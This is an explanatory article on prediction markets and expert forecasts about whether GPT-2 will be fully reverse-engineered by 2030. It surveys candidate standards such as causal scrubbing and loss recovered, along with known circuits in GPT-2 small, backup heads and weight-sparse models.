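# Forecasts on whether GPT-2 will be fully reverse-engineered by 2030

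## What does the question ask, and what have forecasters said?

GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, is a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Anyone can download it and inspect every number inside it, but nobody can yet fully explain how those numbers produce its predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain models in this way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's aim as understanding a neural network "by reverse-engineering its internal computations". The forecasting question "Will mechanistic interpretability be essentially solved for GPT-2 before 2030?" asks whether researchers will finish doing this for GPT-2 by the end of 2029.

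A question with this wording doesn't seem to have a public page on Metaculus or Manifold, the two forecasting sites where one would expect to find it, so it has no author, opening date, probability or resolution criteria (the written rules that decide whether a question resolves YES or NO). Manifold does have several similar questions, one about GPT-2 itself and the others about the progress of the field or language models in general.

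### Why GPT-2 is the test case

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes language models as "grown, not built". Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions are good, and no engineer decides what any parameter is for. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, with about 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Most interpretability work uses the smallest, GPT-2 small.

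Like nearly all language models since, GPT-2 is a transformer. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of 50,257. It turns each token into a list of 768 numbers that also encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, twelve layers then work on these lists in turn, and each layer has two kinds of part. Its 12 attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that a name at the start of a sentence can affect the prediction at the end. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, through 3,072 simple units called neurons. Neither kind of part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the running list of 768 numbers, which researchers call the residual stream:

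stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the 12 heads + output of the MLP

The MLP reads the stream after the heads have written to it. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

That makes 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, few enough to list in a spreadsheet. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask what any single head put into the stream. But every later part reads the whole sum, so the head's effect depends on what dozens of others do with it. Researchers also want to know what the numbers represent, which they describe in terms of features. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that a feature is a property of the input, though he admits that the notion is fuzzy. For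 example, one feature might be that a token ends the phrase "Eiffel Tower", which a model might use to look up another feature, "is in Paris".

Researchers first chose GPT-2 because it is small and open, and kept using it because so many people had already studied it. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, for example, the interpretability company Goodfire checked a newer method for tracing how a model processes information by training its tools on GPT-2 small and looking for mechanisms that earlier researchers had found there. Existing findings make GPT-2 useful for testing new methods, and those methods add to the findings. If any real language model can be completely reverse-engineered, GPT-2 is a good candidate. Nobody has done it yet, and the field as a whole is far from finished. Michaud, Casper and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field's open problems and wrote that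 many must be solved before many of the hoped-for benefits can arrive.

### How the two sites produce a number

On Metaculus, each forecaster enters a probability and can revise it at any time. The community prediction is roughly the median of everyone's latest forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Forecasters stake only a score, not money, so it costs them no more to forecast an event thirty years away than one next week.

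Manifold runs markets in a play currency, mana (written Ṁ). A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the answer is yes, and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it is no. Buying YES raises the price, buying NO lowers it, and the site displays the price as a percentage. An automatic formula takes the other side of most trades, so even a market with few visitors always shows a percentage. How far one bet moves it depends on how much mana is in the market's pool.

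*A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that some people doubt Manifold's results because it uses play money, but defends the site's record. Manifold claims that its forecasts fall on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That may well be right, but the figure is an average over the whole site, and the market on GPT-2 has eight traders.

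### The market on GPT-2

Ihor Kendiukhov's Manifold market, *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, is the closest match to the 2030 question. Its rules call for a broad and lasting consensus among researchers that they fully understand the model's internal operations, in terms of what each contributes to behaviour across a wide range of tasks. The listed signs of such a consensus are explicit declarations at top conferences, agreement in recognised forums, and benchmark studies in which people explain, predict and manipulate the model's behaviour at the level of its mechanisms. An isolated paper isn't enough. The rules specify the "standard" GPT-2 of 2019 but not which of its four sizes, although the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest.

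The title is worded as a question about a percentage, but the rules don't allow partial answers. A commenter pointed out this mismatch, noting that the market resolves YES if the consensus is ever reached and otherwise stays open indefinitely. The commenter suggested at least changing the title, and probably cancelling the market in favour of one with a different structure. As of April 2026, Kendiukhov had done neither, the rules were also unchanged, and the price was 33%.

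It is tempting to read that as a one-in-three chance, and it would be a mistake. A YES share at 33 pays 100 at some unknown date. Somebody certain that the consensus will come in 2055, the nominal closing year on the market's page, and content with a return of just under 4% a year, would pay about 33 for it. Somebody certain that it will come in 2036, who wants nearly 12% a year, would pay the same. So would somebody who expects the matter to be settled next month, with one chance in three of a yes. The price can't tell these people apart. (Manifold softens the problem a little by lending traders back part of the mana tied up in open bets, which the commenter also mentioned.)

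Under the rules, a NO share never pays out, so a holder can profit only by selling it for more than they paid. In an ordinary market with a deadline, the price of YES falls towards zero as the deadline approaches and the event hasn't happened. This market has no deadline, so its YES price has no such tendency to fall.

Anyone who thought a solution before 2030 more likely than not, and trusted the market to recognise it, should have wanted to buy YES shares at 33. Nobody with that view has bet enough mana to push the price past 50. This is only weak evidence about what forecasters believe, because the counts in the table show that hardly anyone has traded.

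| Market | Price | Traders | Mana traded | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov: GPT-2 solved, no deadline | 36% | 6 | Ṁ325 | Manifold, April 2025 |
| | 35% | 7 | Ṁ375 | Manifold, September 2025 |
| | 33% | 8 | Ṁ425 | Manifold, April 2026 |
| duck_master: share of 200 open problems with work by 2025 | 23% | 8 | Ṁ222 | Manifold, September 2024 |
| | resolved at 14% | 8 | Ṁ222 | Manifold, 1 January 2025 |
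| Yudkowsky: an unfamiliar pattern inside a language model by the end of 2026 | 34% | 776 | Ṁ360k | Manifold, 17 January 2025 |
| | 30% | 781 | Ṁ370k | Manifold, 31 January 2025 |
| | 26% | 789 | Ṁ400k | Manifold, between February and November 2025 |
| | 20% | 799 | Ṁ430k | Manifold, November 2025 |
| | 11% | 802 | Ṁ470k | Manifold, December 2025 |

Kendiukhov's market gained one trader and Ṁ50 of trading between April and September 2025, then one more trader and another Ṁ50 by April 2026. The most likely explanation is that two people each bet Ṁ50 on NO, and that these bets caused the entire drop from 36% to 33%.

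### A market that ended, and overshot

In December 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. The following July a user called duck_master opened the Manifold market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). The public tables that tracked the list then showed existing work on 12 of the problems. The market resolved to the fraction of problems solved, so a price of 23% was a forecast that about 46 would be solved.

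The final count was 29, or 14.5%, which duck_master rounded down. Traders had expected well over one and a half times that many. The word "solved" in the title is an overstatement, because duck_master counted every problem for which the tables listed any work. The count may also have missed problems that researchers had worked on, because it depended on people keeping the tables up to date, and they didn't always do so. For example, one of the 29 appeared in only one of the two tables.

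This is weak evidence that forecasters are too hopeful about interpretability. The market had the same eight traders and the same Ṁ222 of trading in September 2024 as at the end, so apparently nobody bet in the last three months, although anyone could have found the answer by sorting a public spreadsheet. The most successful trader made Ṁ24. The price was wrong because correcting it wasn't worth anybody's time, and the same could easily be true of Kendiukhov's market, where the prospective reward is smaller and much further off.

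### Yudkowsky's market

The only market here with many traders, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern …?*, asks a different question. It asks whether anyone will uncover a pattern inside a language model that AI and cognitive science did not know in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher best known for warnings about AI, started from a paper that located the fact "The Eiffel Tower is in France" inside GPT-J, an open model larger than GPT-2, and altered it so that the model behaved as if the tower stood in Rome. He was unimpressed by this type of finding because programmers in the early decades of AI could have written that fact by hand. Yudkowsky is the market's judge, and he sold Ṁ564 of NO shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

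The bar is high enough to exclude a map of places by coordinates or a rediscovered statistical method such as k-nearest neighbours (classifying a thing by the known examples most like it). One trader offered a paper showing that models link people to their attributes by attaching matching marker vectors to both. Another replied that old symbolic programs did the same with expressions like lives(Alice, Paris). Victor Levoso, who said he was the top bettor on YES, asked for the simplest behaviour whose explanation would qualify, and got the answer "Being able to talk like a person."

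Levoso also made the best case for optimism on the page, arguing that interpretability is about as hard as an ordinary science and looked harder because hardly anyone had tried it until recently. Levoso noted that some of the simplest ideas had worked as soon as people tested them, and argued that new behaviours must consist of smaller components that people can understand one at a time. If researchers came to understand language models completely and the market still resolved NO, Levoso added, then the idea of a pattern unknown in 2006 was probably incoherent. Another trader had raised a similar possibility, suggesting that everything in a model might come down to a dozen familiar components in a new arrangement.

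That exchange shows why the price gives little information about GPT-2. Researchers could explain all of GPT-2 without finding anything that would have surprised a cognitive scientist in 2006. They could also find one strange and useful pattern in a much larger model while most of GPT-2 remained unexplained.

### Do the prices follow the research?

Yudkowsky's market has enough trading for its price changes to be worth interpreting. Its price fell from 34% in January 2025 to 11% that December. The price of a market with a deadline should fall as time passes without a qualifying discovery, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that traders lost confidence. Suppose that in January traders thought such a discovery equally likely at any moment up to the end of 2026. If λ is the yearly rate of qualifying discoveries and t is the number of years remaining, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt).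 A price of 34% with 1.95 years left gives λ ≈ 0.21. At that rate, the price should have been about 21% in mid-November 2025, close to the actual price of 20%.

These prices therefore show no sign that traders changed their minds about the pace of research over most of a year. During that time, in March 2025, Anthropic published work that traced intermediate steps of reasoning inside its model Claude, and a commenter on the market linked to it as "vaguely related". The price did move in between, including when a single purchase of Ṁ3,000 raised it from 32% to 35% at some point in 2025. The buyer cited reasons related to word statistics and scaling laws, neither of which was new that year.

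In December, however, the price was 11%, while the same arithmetic predicts about 20%. Traders exchanged about Ṁ40,000 between the November and December readings, compared with Ṁ70,000 in the ten months before. The obvious possible explanation is a post published on 1 December 2025 by Lewis Smith, Nanda and six others. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year, towards problems more directly relevant to safety. The timing fits, but little else supports the link. None of the comments mentions the post, only three new traders arrived, and one large holder changing position could produce the same fall. The team's change of priorities is also at most indirect evidence about whether somebody else would find a new pattern within thirteen months.

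Kendiukhov's market was at 35% before the same announcement and 33% after it. A single Ṁ50 bet seems to account for the difference.

### Predictions from people in the field

Some people with a stake in the answer have been much bolder than the markets. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, predicted that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Taken literally, that would include GPT-2, two years before the 2030 deadline. Ho's company sells tools for interpreting models, and he gave no test that could show his forecast to be wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more careful, writing of a "tantalizing possibility" that the field could succeed before AI systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He gave no probability.

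In another market, Manifold's *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?*, one trader expected no clean boundaries between a model's parts. Many components would each contribute a little to a task, and the model couldn't do the task without them, but a "module" that included them all would be most of the network. The market's creator replied that this would probably mean NO, depending on how tangled the parts turned out to be. The same doubt applies to GPT-2 as much as to larger models.

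Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, made a prediction market on whether the ambitious version of the field, which aims for full understanding of a model, will succeed by 2028. The market's exact wording and price are not available. Gao wanted the price to show whether people believe that full understanding is a good research direction. One critic objected that it can't show that. The critic doubted that anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028, but still thought the work worth doing because rigorous study of small systems could test the assumptions behind more popular methods. A low price would then discourage research that was useful in other ways. Gao replied that a market needs a clear criterion for success and that the critic was free to open a different one.

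Another participant asked whether a solution found by AI would count, since nearly every route to YES they could imagine relied heavily on AI help, and Gao said it would. If AI killed everyone first, the market would resolve as N/A, which returns all bets, or perhaps as NO. Gao also leaned towards N/A if people solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) by other means and only then turned to interpretability. Because of these exceptions, the price is closer to the chance of success by 2028 assuming neither happens first than to the overall chance.

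## What would count as "essentially solved"?

The question has no written rules, so anyone judging it in 2030 would first have to pick a standard. Researchers and market authors have proposed several, and the same research could pass one and score near zero on another. The proposed standards range in strictness from researchers agreeing that they understand GPT-2 to researchers rewriting it.

### Agreement among researchers

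Under the consensus rules of Kendiukhov's market, a judge would only have to read what researchers say about GPT-2, without examining the model. The rules on Manifold are also inconsistent. The introduction requires researchers to sufficiently understand "the majority" of GPT-2's computations, while the criteria below it require full understanding. A judge who followed the introduction could resolve YES with almost half of those computations unexplained.

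Researchers can also agree on an explanation that turns out to be incomplete. Induction heads, among the field's best-known findings, are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, they favour "Potter" after the next "Harry". *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a published dialogue, discusses replacing such a head with code that does only this. Two guesses were that the code would preserve 10–20% of the head's contribution. Nanda replied that he had never thought these heads did nothing else, and that finding them at all showed that models have some structure.

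A consensus test could also wrongly exclude a real solution. Consensus takes years to form, so a complete explanation published in late 2029 would probably not be accepted by the deadline.

### Predicting what the model will do

A judge could instead ask researchers to predict what GPT-2 will do with new inputs. They would have to do this without running the model, because running a copy would give perfect predictions without explaining how GPT-2 works. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that running a complex agent in its environment is generally the most efficient way to predict it, and that simpler models of the agent support only limited predictions. The argument concerns future AI systems acting in the world, but part of it applies here. GPT-2 gives a probability to each of 50,257 tokens at every step, and nobody will work those out by hand. The judge would have to accept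 coarser predictions, such as which of two names GPT-2 will give the higher probability.

One participant in the 2023 dialogue suggested a more demanding version, which involves training a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then asking researchers to discover the trigger from the model's internals. For GPT-2, a judge could ask for ordinary-looking sentences on which the explanation predicts that the model will make a strange mistake.

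Success would be impressive, but it would cover only the behaviours the judge thought to test. Researchers can also learn a lot about a model by trying inputs and observing its outputs, so the judge would need to check that the explanation did better than this method.

### Replacing parts of the model with the explanation

A broader test is to replace part of the model with the explanation's output and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting ordinary text. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. They compare three losses: the original model's, the loss after ablation (switching the part off or replacing its output with something uninformative), and the loss with the explanation in place.

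loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) / (ablated loss − original loss)

In an invented example, the original loss is 3.3, ablation raises it to 10.3, and the explanation brings it back to 3.65. Loss recovered is then (10.3 − 3.65) / (10.3 − 3.3) = 6.65 / 7 = 95%.

That score overstates how complete the explanation is, because the ablated model is a very weak baseline. Its loss of 10.3 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 30,000 for the right token, hardly better than picking from the vocabulary at random. An explanation that captured only common words and basic grammar would therefore recover most of the difference in loss. If a gentler ablation had raised the loss only to 5.0, the original explanation would score 79%.

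Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a more informative comparison: how much computing power would it take to train a model that does only as well as this one does with the explanation in place? The answer depends on how quickly loss falls as training compute grows. Suppose, again only for illustration, that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Then

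share of compute = (3.3 / 3.65)^(1/0.05) ≈ 0.13

The explanation that recovered 95% of the loss reduces the model's performance to that of one trained with about 13% of the compute. With an exponent of −0.1 the figure would be about 36%, so the result depends heavily on the assumed exponent, but the gap is large either way. Gao and colleagues measured such a gap in GPT-4. Their replacement for the activations (the numbers passing through the model) at one layer recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the model then performed only as well as one trained with 10% of the compute.

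In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a large model should have to recover about 99% of the model's performance. By his rough estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5, so it may have missed everything that made GPT-4 worth worrying about. Nanda found this point compelling but doubted that 99% was necessary. He expected models to be largely "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in messy ways, and thought that some of the lost performance comes from clumsy ablations, which put the model into states it never normally enters. Greenblatt saw no reason to blame the ablations when the explanation might be wrong.

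Greenblatt also said it would be very impressive to explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium, the 355-million-parameter version, well enough that it still performs as well as GPT-2 small. A judge could check this easily because OpenAI released both models. An explanation that fails this test loses all the performance gained from the extra 231 million parameters. OpenAI released no GPT-2 model smaller than GPT-2 small, so someone would have to train one to apply the same test to GPT-2 small.

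### Causal scrubbing

An explanation can identify the right parts of a model and still be wrong about what they do. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test all of an explanation's claims together. If an explanation is right that a part responds only to one property of the input, replacing that part's activation with its activation on any other input with the same property should not worsen the model's performance.

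The post illustrates this with a small model that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and a further part, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. A test that starts from the input (5, 6, 7) could go like this:

1. Begin at the output, which should depend only on D's answer. That answer is yes for (5, 6, 7), so choose at random another input for which it is also yes, such as (8, 0, 4), and work out D's activation from that one.
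2. D should depend only on the answers of A and B, which are yes and no for (8, 0, 4). Choose a random input whose first number is above 3 to supply A's activation, and a different one whose second number is 3 or less to supply B's.
3. Replace whatever the hypothesis calls irrelevant. C's activation can come from any input at all, and so can the second and third numbers that feed into A.
4. Run the rest of the model on this patchwork and record the loss. Repeat with many inputs and many random choices, then compare the average with the original model's loss.

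If A secretly makes use of the third number, the shuffling destroys that information and the loss rises.

Redwood replaces a part's activation with one from another input because the older methods, setting it to zero or to its average, can mislead. An appendix to the post *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model with a backup module that turns on when the main module is silent. Zeroing the main module turns on the backup, which makes the main module look useless. The backup stays off if the main module instead gets an activation from the wrong input, so the model's performance visibly suffers.

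Redwood tested explanations of two models far simpler than GPT-2. The first was a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. Two versions of the explanation that each left out some detail recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the full version recovered 72%. The second was a two-layer model with induction heads. The simple textbook account of those heads recovered 35% of performance, which rose to 86% after the researchers added several extra pathways.

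A judge could ask for a written hypothesis covering the whole of GPT-2, scrub it on ordinary text, and require a minimum score set in advance. The judge would also have to limit the hypothesis's length or complexity. Otherwise, a hypothesis could claim that every detail of every part matters, which would permit no swaps and score 100% without explaining anything. The method also misses some errors. It can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the test data, and it can pass an explanation that ignores parts that suppress other parts.

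A few months after publication, one Redwood researcher wrote that their biggest regret about the project was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. Buck Shlegeris, another participant in the 2023 dialogue, later concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that nobody was likely to. Shlegeris also suggested that so few researchers had adopted causal scrubbing because it makes their explanations look bad.

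### Erasing and rewriting the model

Noa Nabeshima set a higher bar in a Manifold market on the largest annual revenue a single company will get from interpretability work in 2028. In the market's description, one test of whether research counts as mechanistic interpretability is whether someone can afterwards "erase and rewrite large parts of the model while maintaining performance". Nabeshima called this a high bar that some genuine work in the field would miss, and didn't offer it as a definition of "solved". It would still work well as one, because it is close to what an engineer would mean by reverse-engineering.

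Rewriting a part of the model requires more knowledge than causal scrubbing does. In causal scrubbing, every activation still comes from the original model, so a researcher has to specify which part corresponds to which step, but not how that part turns an answer into 768 particular numbers. Somebody rewriting the part has to know that too, or later parts won't be able to use the result.

Researchers could delete, say, half of GPT-2's layers, write replacements from their explanation, and measure the loss. A judge would have to forbid them from training the replacements on the original's behaviour, because that could restore performance without showing how the old layers worked. The judge would also have to set numerical thresholds for "large parts" and "maintaining performance".

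### A score of zero

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding, which Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had turned away from in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But Gao concedes that the strongest metrics researchers can think of give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques".

Gao thinks progress can still be measured. Researchers can start with weaker metrics, improve their scores, and then move to stricter ones. For features, the test is whether a written explanation can simulate the activations well enough to replace them. For circuits (the sets of parts that carry out a behaviour), the test is whether the circuit passes causal scrubbing or a better test. In Gao's recent work on specially trained sparse models, the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with its average over all the training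 text, rather than its average on examples of the task. This is slightly harder to pass, but still easier than full causal scrubbing. Gao compares this with progress in AI capabilities, which has been fast and measurable although nobody can define artificial general intelligence precisely.

The comparison is fair as a defence of the research, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. A score that has always been zero has no trend to extrapolate, and rising scores on easier tests don't show how many harder ones remain. Gao also admits to an incentive problem, much like the one Shlegeris described. A researcher who adopts a stricter metric does more work for a result that looks no more impressive.

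### Can anyone understand all of it?

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model without handing the job to another system, the model contains too much detail about the world for a human to hold. If the person may take as long as they like and look up only what each question requires, they still can't be certain of an answer until they rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that overturns it, which again means accounting for everything. The remaining option is to settle for good but fallible arguments. The commenter thought these would also be hard to make in practice, because some parts of a model compensate when others fail and some work against others, and questioned whether a project with that goal should still be called ambitious.

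One answer is that nobody holds all of a large computer program in their head either, yet engineers understand such programs well enough to repair them. But programmers divide their work into pieces with limited connections, and nothing forces a trained model to be divided that way, especially one whose parts all share a residual stream. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach on more practical grounds, saying that a research agenda is promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. That argument supports funding the work, but it gives little reason to expect a solution before 2030.

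A related worry is that GPT-2 may have learned thousands of minor habits, each useful in a few sentences, and a short explanation would have to leave most of them out. Rohin Shah, commenting on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, said that existing methods reach 99% of loss recovered only by including a large fraction of the model, and guessed that the reason was the models themselves. A commenter called johnswentworth instead expected the methods to be at fault because they are still primitive, and thought researchers should keep investigating whatever their explanation misses until they reach 99%. Shah replied that people had tried this and it wasn't enough. Shah was still optimistic about interpretability because it might be useful well below 99%, though the 2030 question isn't about usefulness.

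The evidence so far seems to favor Shah's side, because the induction account needed repeated amendments to reach 86% in a two-layer model, though a better method is still possible. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised a third possibility, that every small region of the data has its own good explanation but no single explanation covers them all. A judge would then have to decide whether a large enough collection of local explanations counts as a solution.

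### Choices that could flip the answer

If someone has an excellent explanation of GPT-2 small by the end of 2029, whether that settles the question depends partly on which version of GPT-2 it refers to. Most researchers would probably accept the small model, since it is the one they study, but a strict judge could insist on the version with 1.5 billion parameters. Success on one wouldn't automatically carry over to the other. Gao and colleagues found that, in a family of models built like GPT-4, larger models needed larger dictionaries of features to reach the same accuracy.

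The judge would also have to decide whether a solution must include the facts GPT-2 has stored. Researchers might work out how GPT-2 retrieves a fact, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, without listing every fact it has memorised or locating each one. Most people would call that understanding the algorithm. But the explanation would do worse on tests based on loss, because each missing fact makes some predictions worse. Nanda expects factual knowledge to be spread across many MLP layers, so a complete list could be extremely long.

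The hardest choice may be whether a human has to understand the explanation. Gao's market would accept a solution found by AI, but people might still be able to read and check it. An AI system might produce an explanation that passes causal scrubbing but is millions of lines long and that no person can follow. A judge who relied on a replacement test would have to resolve YES for such an explanation. Under Kendiukhov's rules, the outcome would depend on whether researchers would say they fully understood a model when they could not follow the explanation themselves. Redwood Research envisioned uses for explanations that no human or AI understands, such as automatically comparing the reasons why a trusted and an untrusted model behave alike.

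## How much of GPT-2 have circuits explained, and could AI do the rest?

Most of what researchers know about GPT-2's inner workings comes from circuits, each of which covers one narrow type of sentence. The best-known circuit covers sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They then identified the attention heads responsible.

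### How GPT-2 picks "Mary"

You can find the right answer by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appear twice, and outputting the one that remains. The heads do something close to this.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads find the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply the same information by another route, with help from heads that copy information from each token to the next.
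2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) collect this information from the second "John" and use it to steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads, which could otherwise draw on either name, now draw mainly on "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

Two other heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Eight more are backups that take over if the name movers fail. The whole circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

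Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the prediction. They measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56. For each head, they replaced the signal it sent along one chosen route with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, then checked how much the difference shrank. Changing one route at a time let them distinguish heads that affect the prediction directly from heads that affect it only through other heads.

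### How complete is the circuit?

In the first test, which measured faithfulness, the model kept 87% of the original score difference when every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average output.

The second, completeness, tested whether the circuit and the full model behave alike after losing the same heads. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that made the two differ by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original score difference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't capture. The circuit did better on the third test, minimality, because every head contributed at least 1% of the score difference once the researchers had removed a suitable set of others.

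A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the two opposing heads came even closer to the full model's score than the 26-head version did, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete explanation.

The circuit's largest omission is the MLPs, which have twice as many weights as the attention heads. The researchers left them running in all the main experiments. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of those together left the model unable to do the task.

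The replacement outputs also came from sentences with the same grammar, so they still carried the information that a name should come next. The circuit explains why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

The explanation did yield a useful prediction. If GPT-2 rules out John because John appears twice, then mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. When the researchers tested this, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from under 1%. They conceded that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand what the heads do in the altered sentences.

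### A second circuit, and stricter tests

The next well-known circuit does include MLPs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible ending is above 32. A few attention heads pass the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. The circuit recovered 89.5% of the model's performance. When they fed misleading input to the circuit and correct input to everything else, the model favoured impossible years.

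Both results are now several years old, and neither circuit has done well on stricter tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested circuits against three criteria. An ideal circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model on a given example as to do worse. When the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's. The circuit should also have no unnecessary connections. Both GPT-2 circuits failed all three tests. The standard is achievable, since two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into small models passed all three.

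The circuits still outperformed random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could delete about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either less faithful. This doesn't contradict the earlier minimality result, which was about whole heads.

The 26 heads make up 18% of the total, but researchers know what they do in only one type of sentence, and a head's role can change with the text. The induction heads, for example, usually help to continue repeated text, but here they mark the position of a name.

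Researchers also have a shortage of tasks to study. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests interpretability methods on four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science. GPT-2 small scored 92% on the first and 10% or less on the rest. It is good at predicting ordinary text, which isn't divided into tasks with right answers, and nobody knows how many circuits it would take to explain those predictions.

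### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They had expected the circuit to fail.

This makes ablation results hard to interpret, because a head that seems useless may have a substitute. Researchers can instead measure what a head contributes directly to the prediction while the model is intact, but the two measures often disagree. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour in other language models, where a later layer appears to take over after researchers ablate an earlier layer's heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this repair head by head in Pythia-1B, an open model, across a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers had substitutes, but the repair was imperfect, and removing a head usually had a small but noticeable effect.

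Causal scrubbing swaps in activations from other inputs, but this doesn't fully avoid the problem, since the Pythia experiments used such swaps and still found self-repair. Testing heads in combination would reveal the substitutes, but 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43 possible combinations, so researchers can only test a sample of them.

It's also unclear whether a complete explanation should include the backups. They do little in normal use, so a description of the intact model could arguably leave them out, but it would then wrongly predict what happens when somebody removes a name mover.

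### Training a model that is easier to read

One response is to train models that are easier to interpret instead of trying to untangle existing ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained at the end of training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

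They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and 9 connections. An early MLP produces two signals, one marking any opening quote and one showing whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

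Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had looked for.

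The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and nobody has yet scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. More importantly for the 2030 question, they are new models, so someone could explain one completely without explaining GPT-2.

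Gao and colleagues made a start on connecting sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model had just four layers, and the researchers called the results preliminary.

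Others have tried making GPT-2 itself sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that reduces the number of attention connections in GPT-2. The resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%, so much of what researchers learn from the sparse version may not apply to the original.

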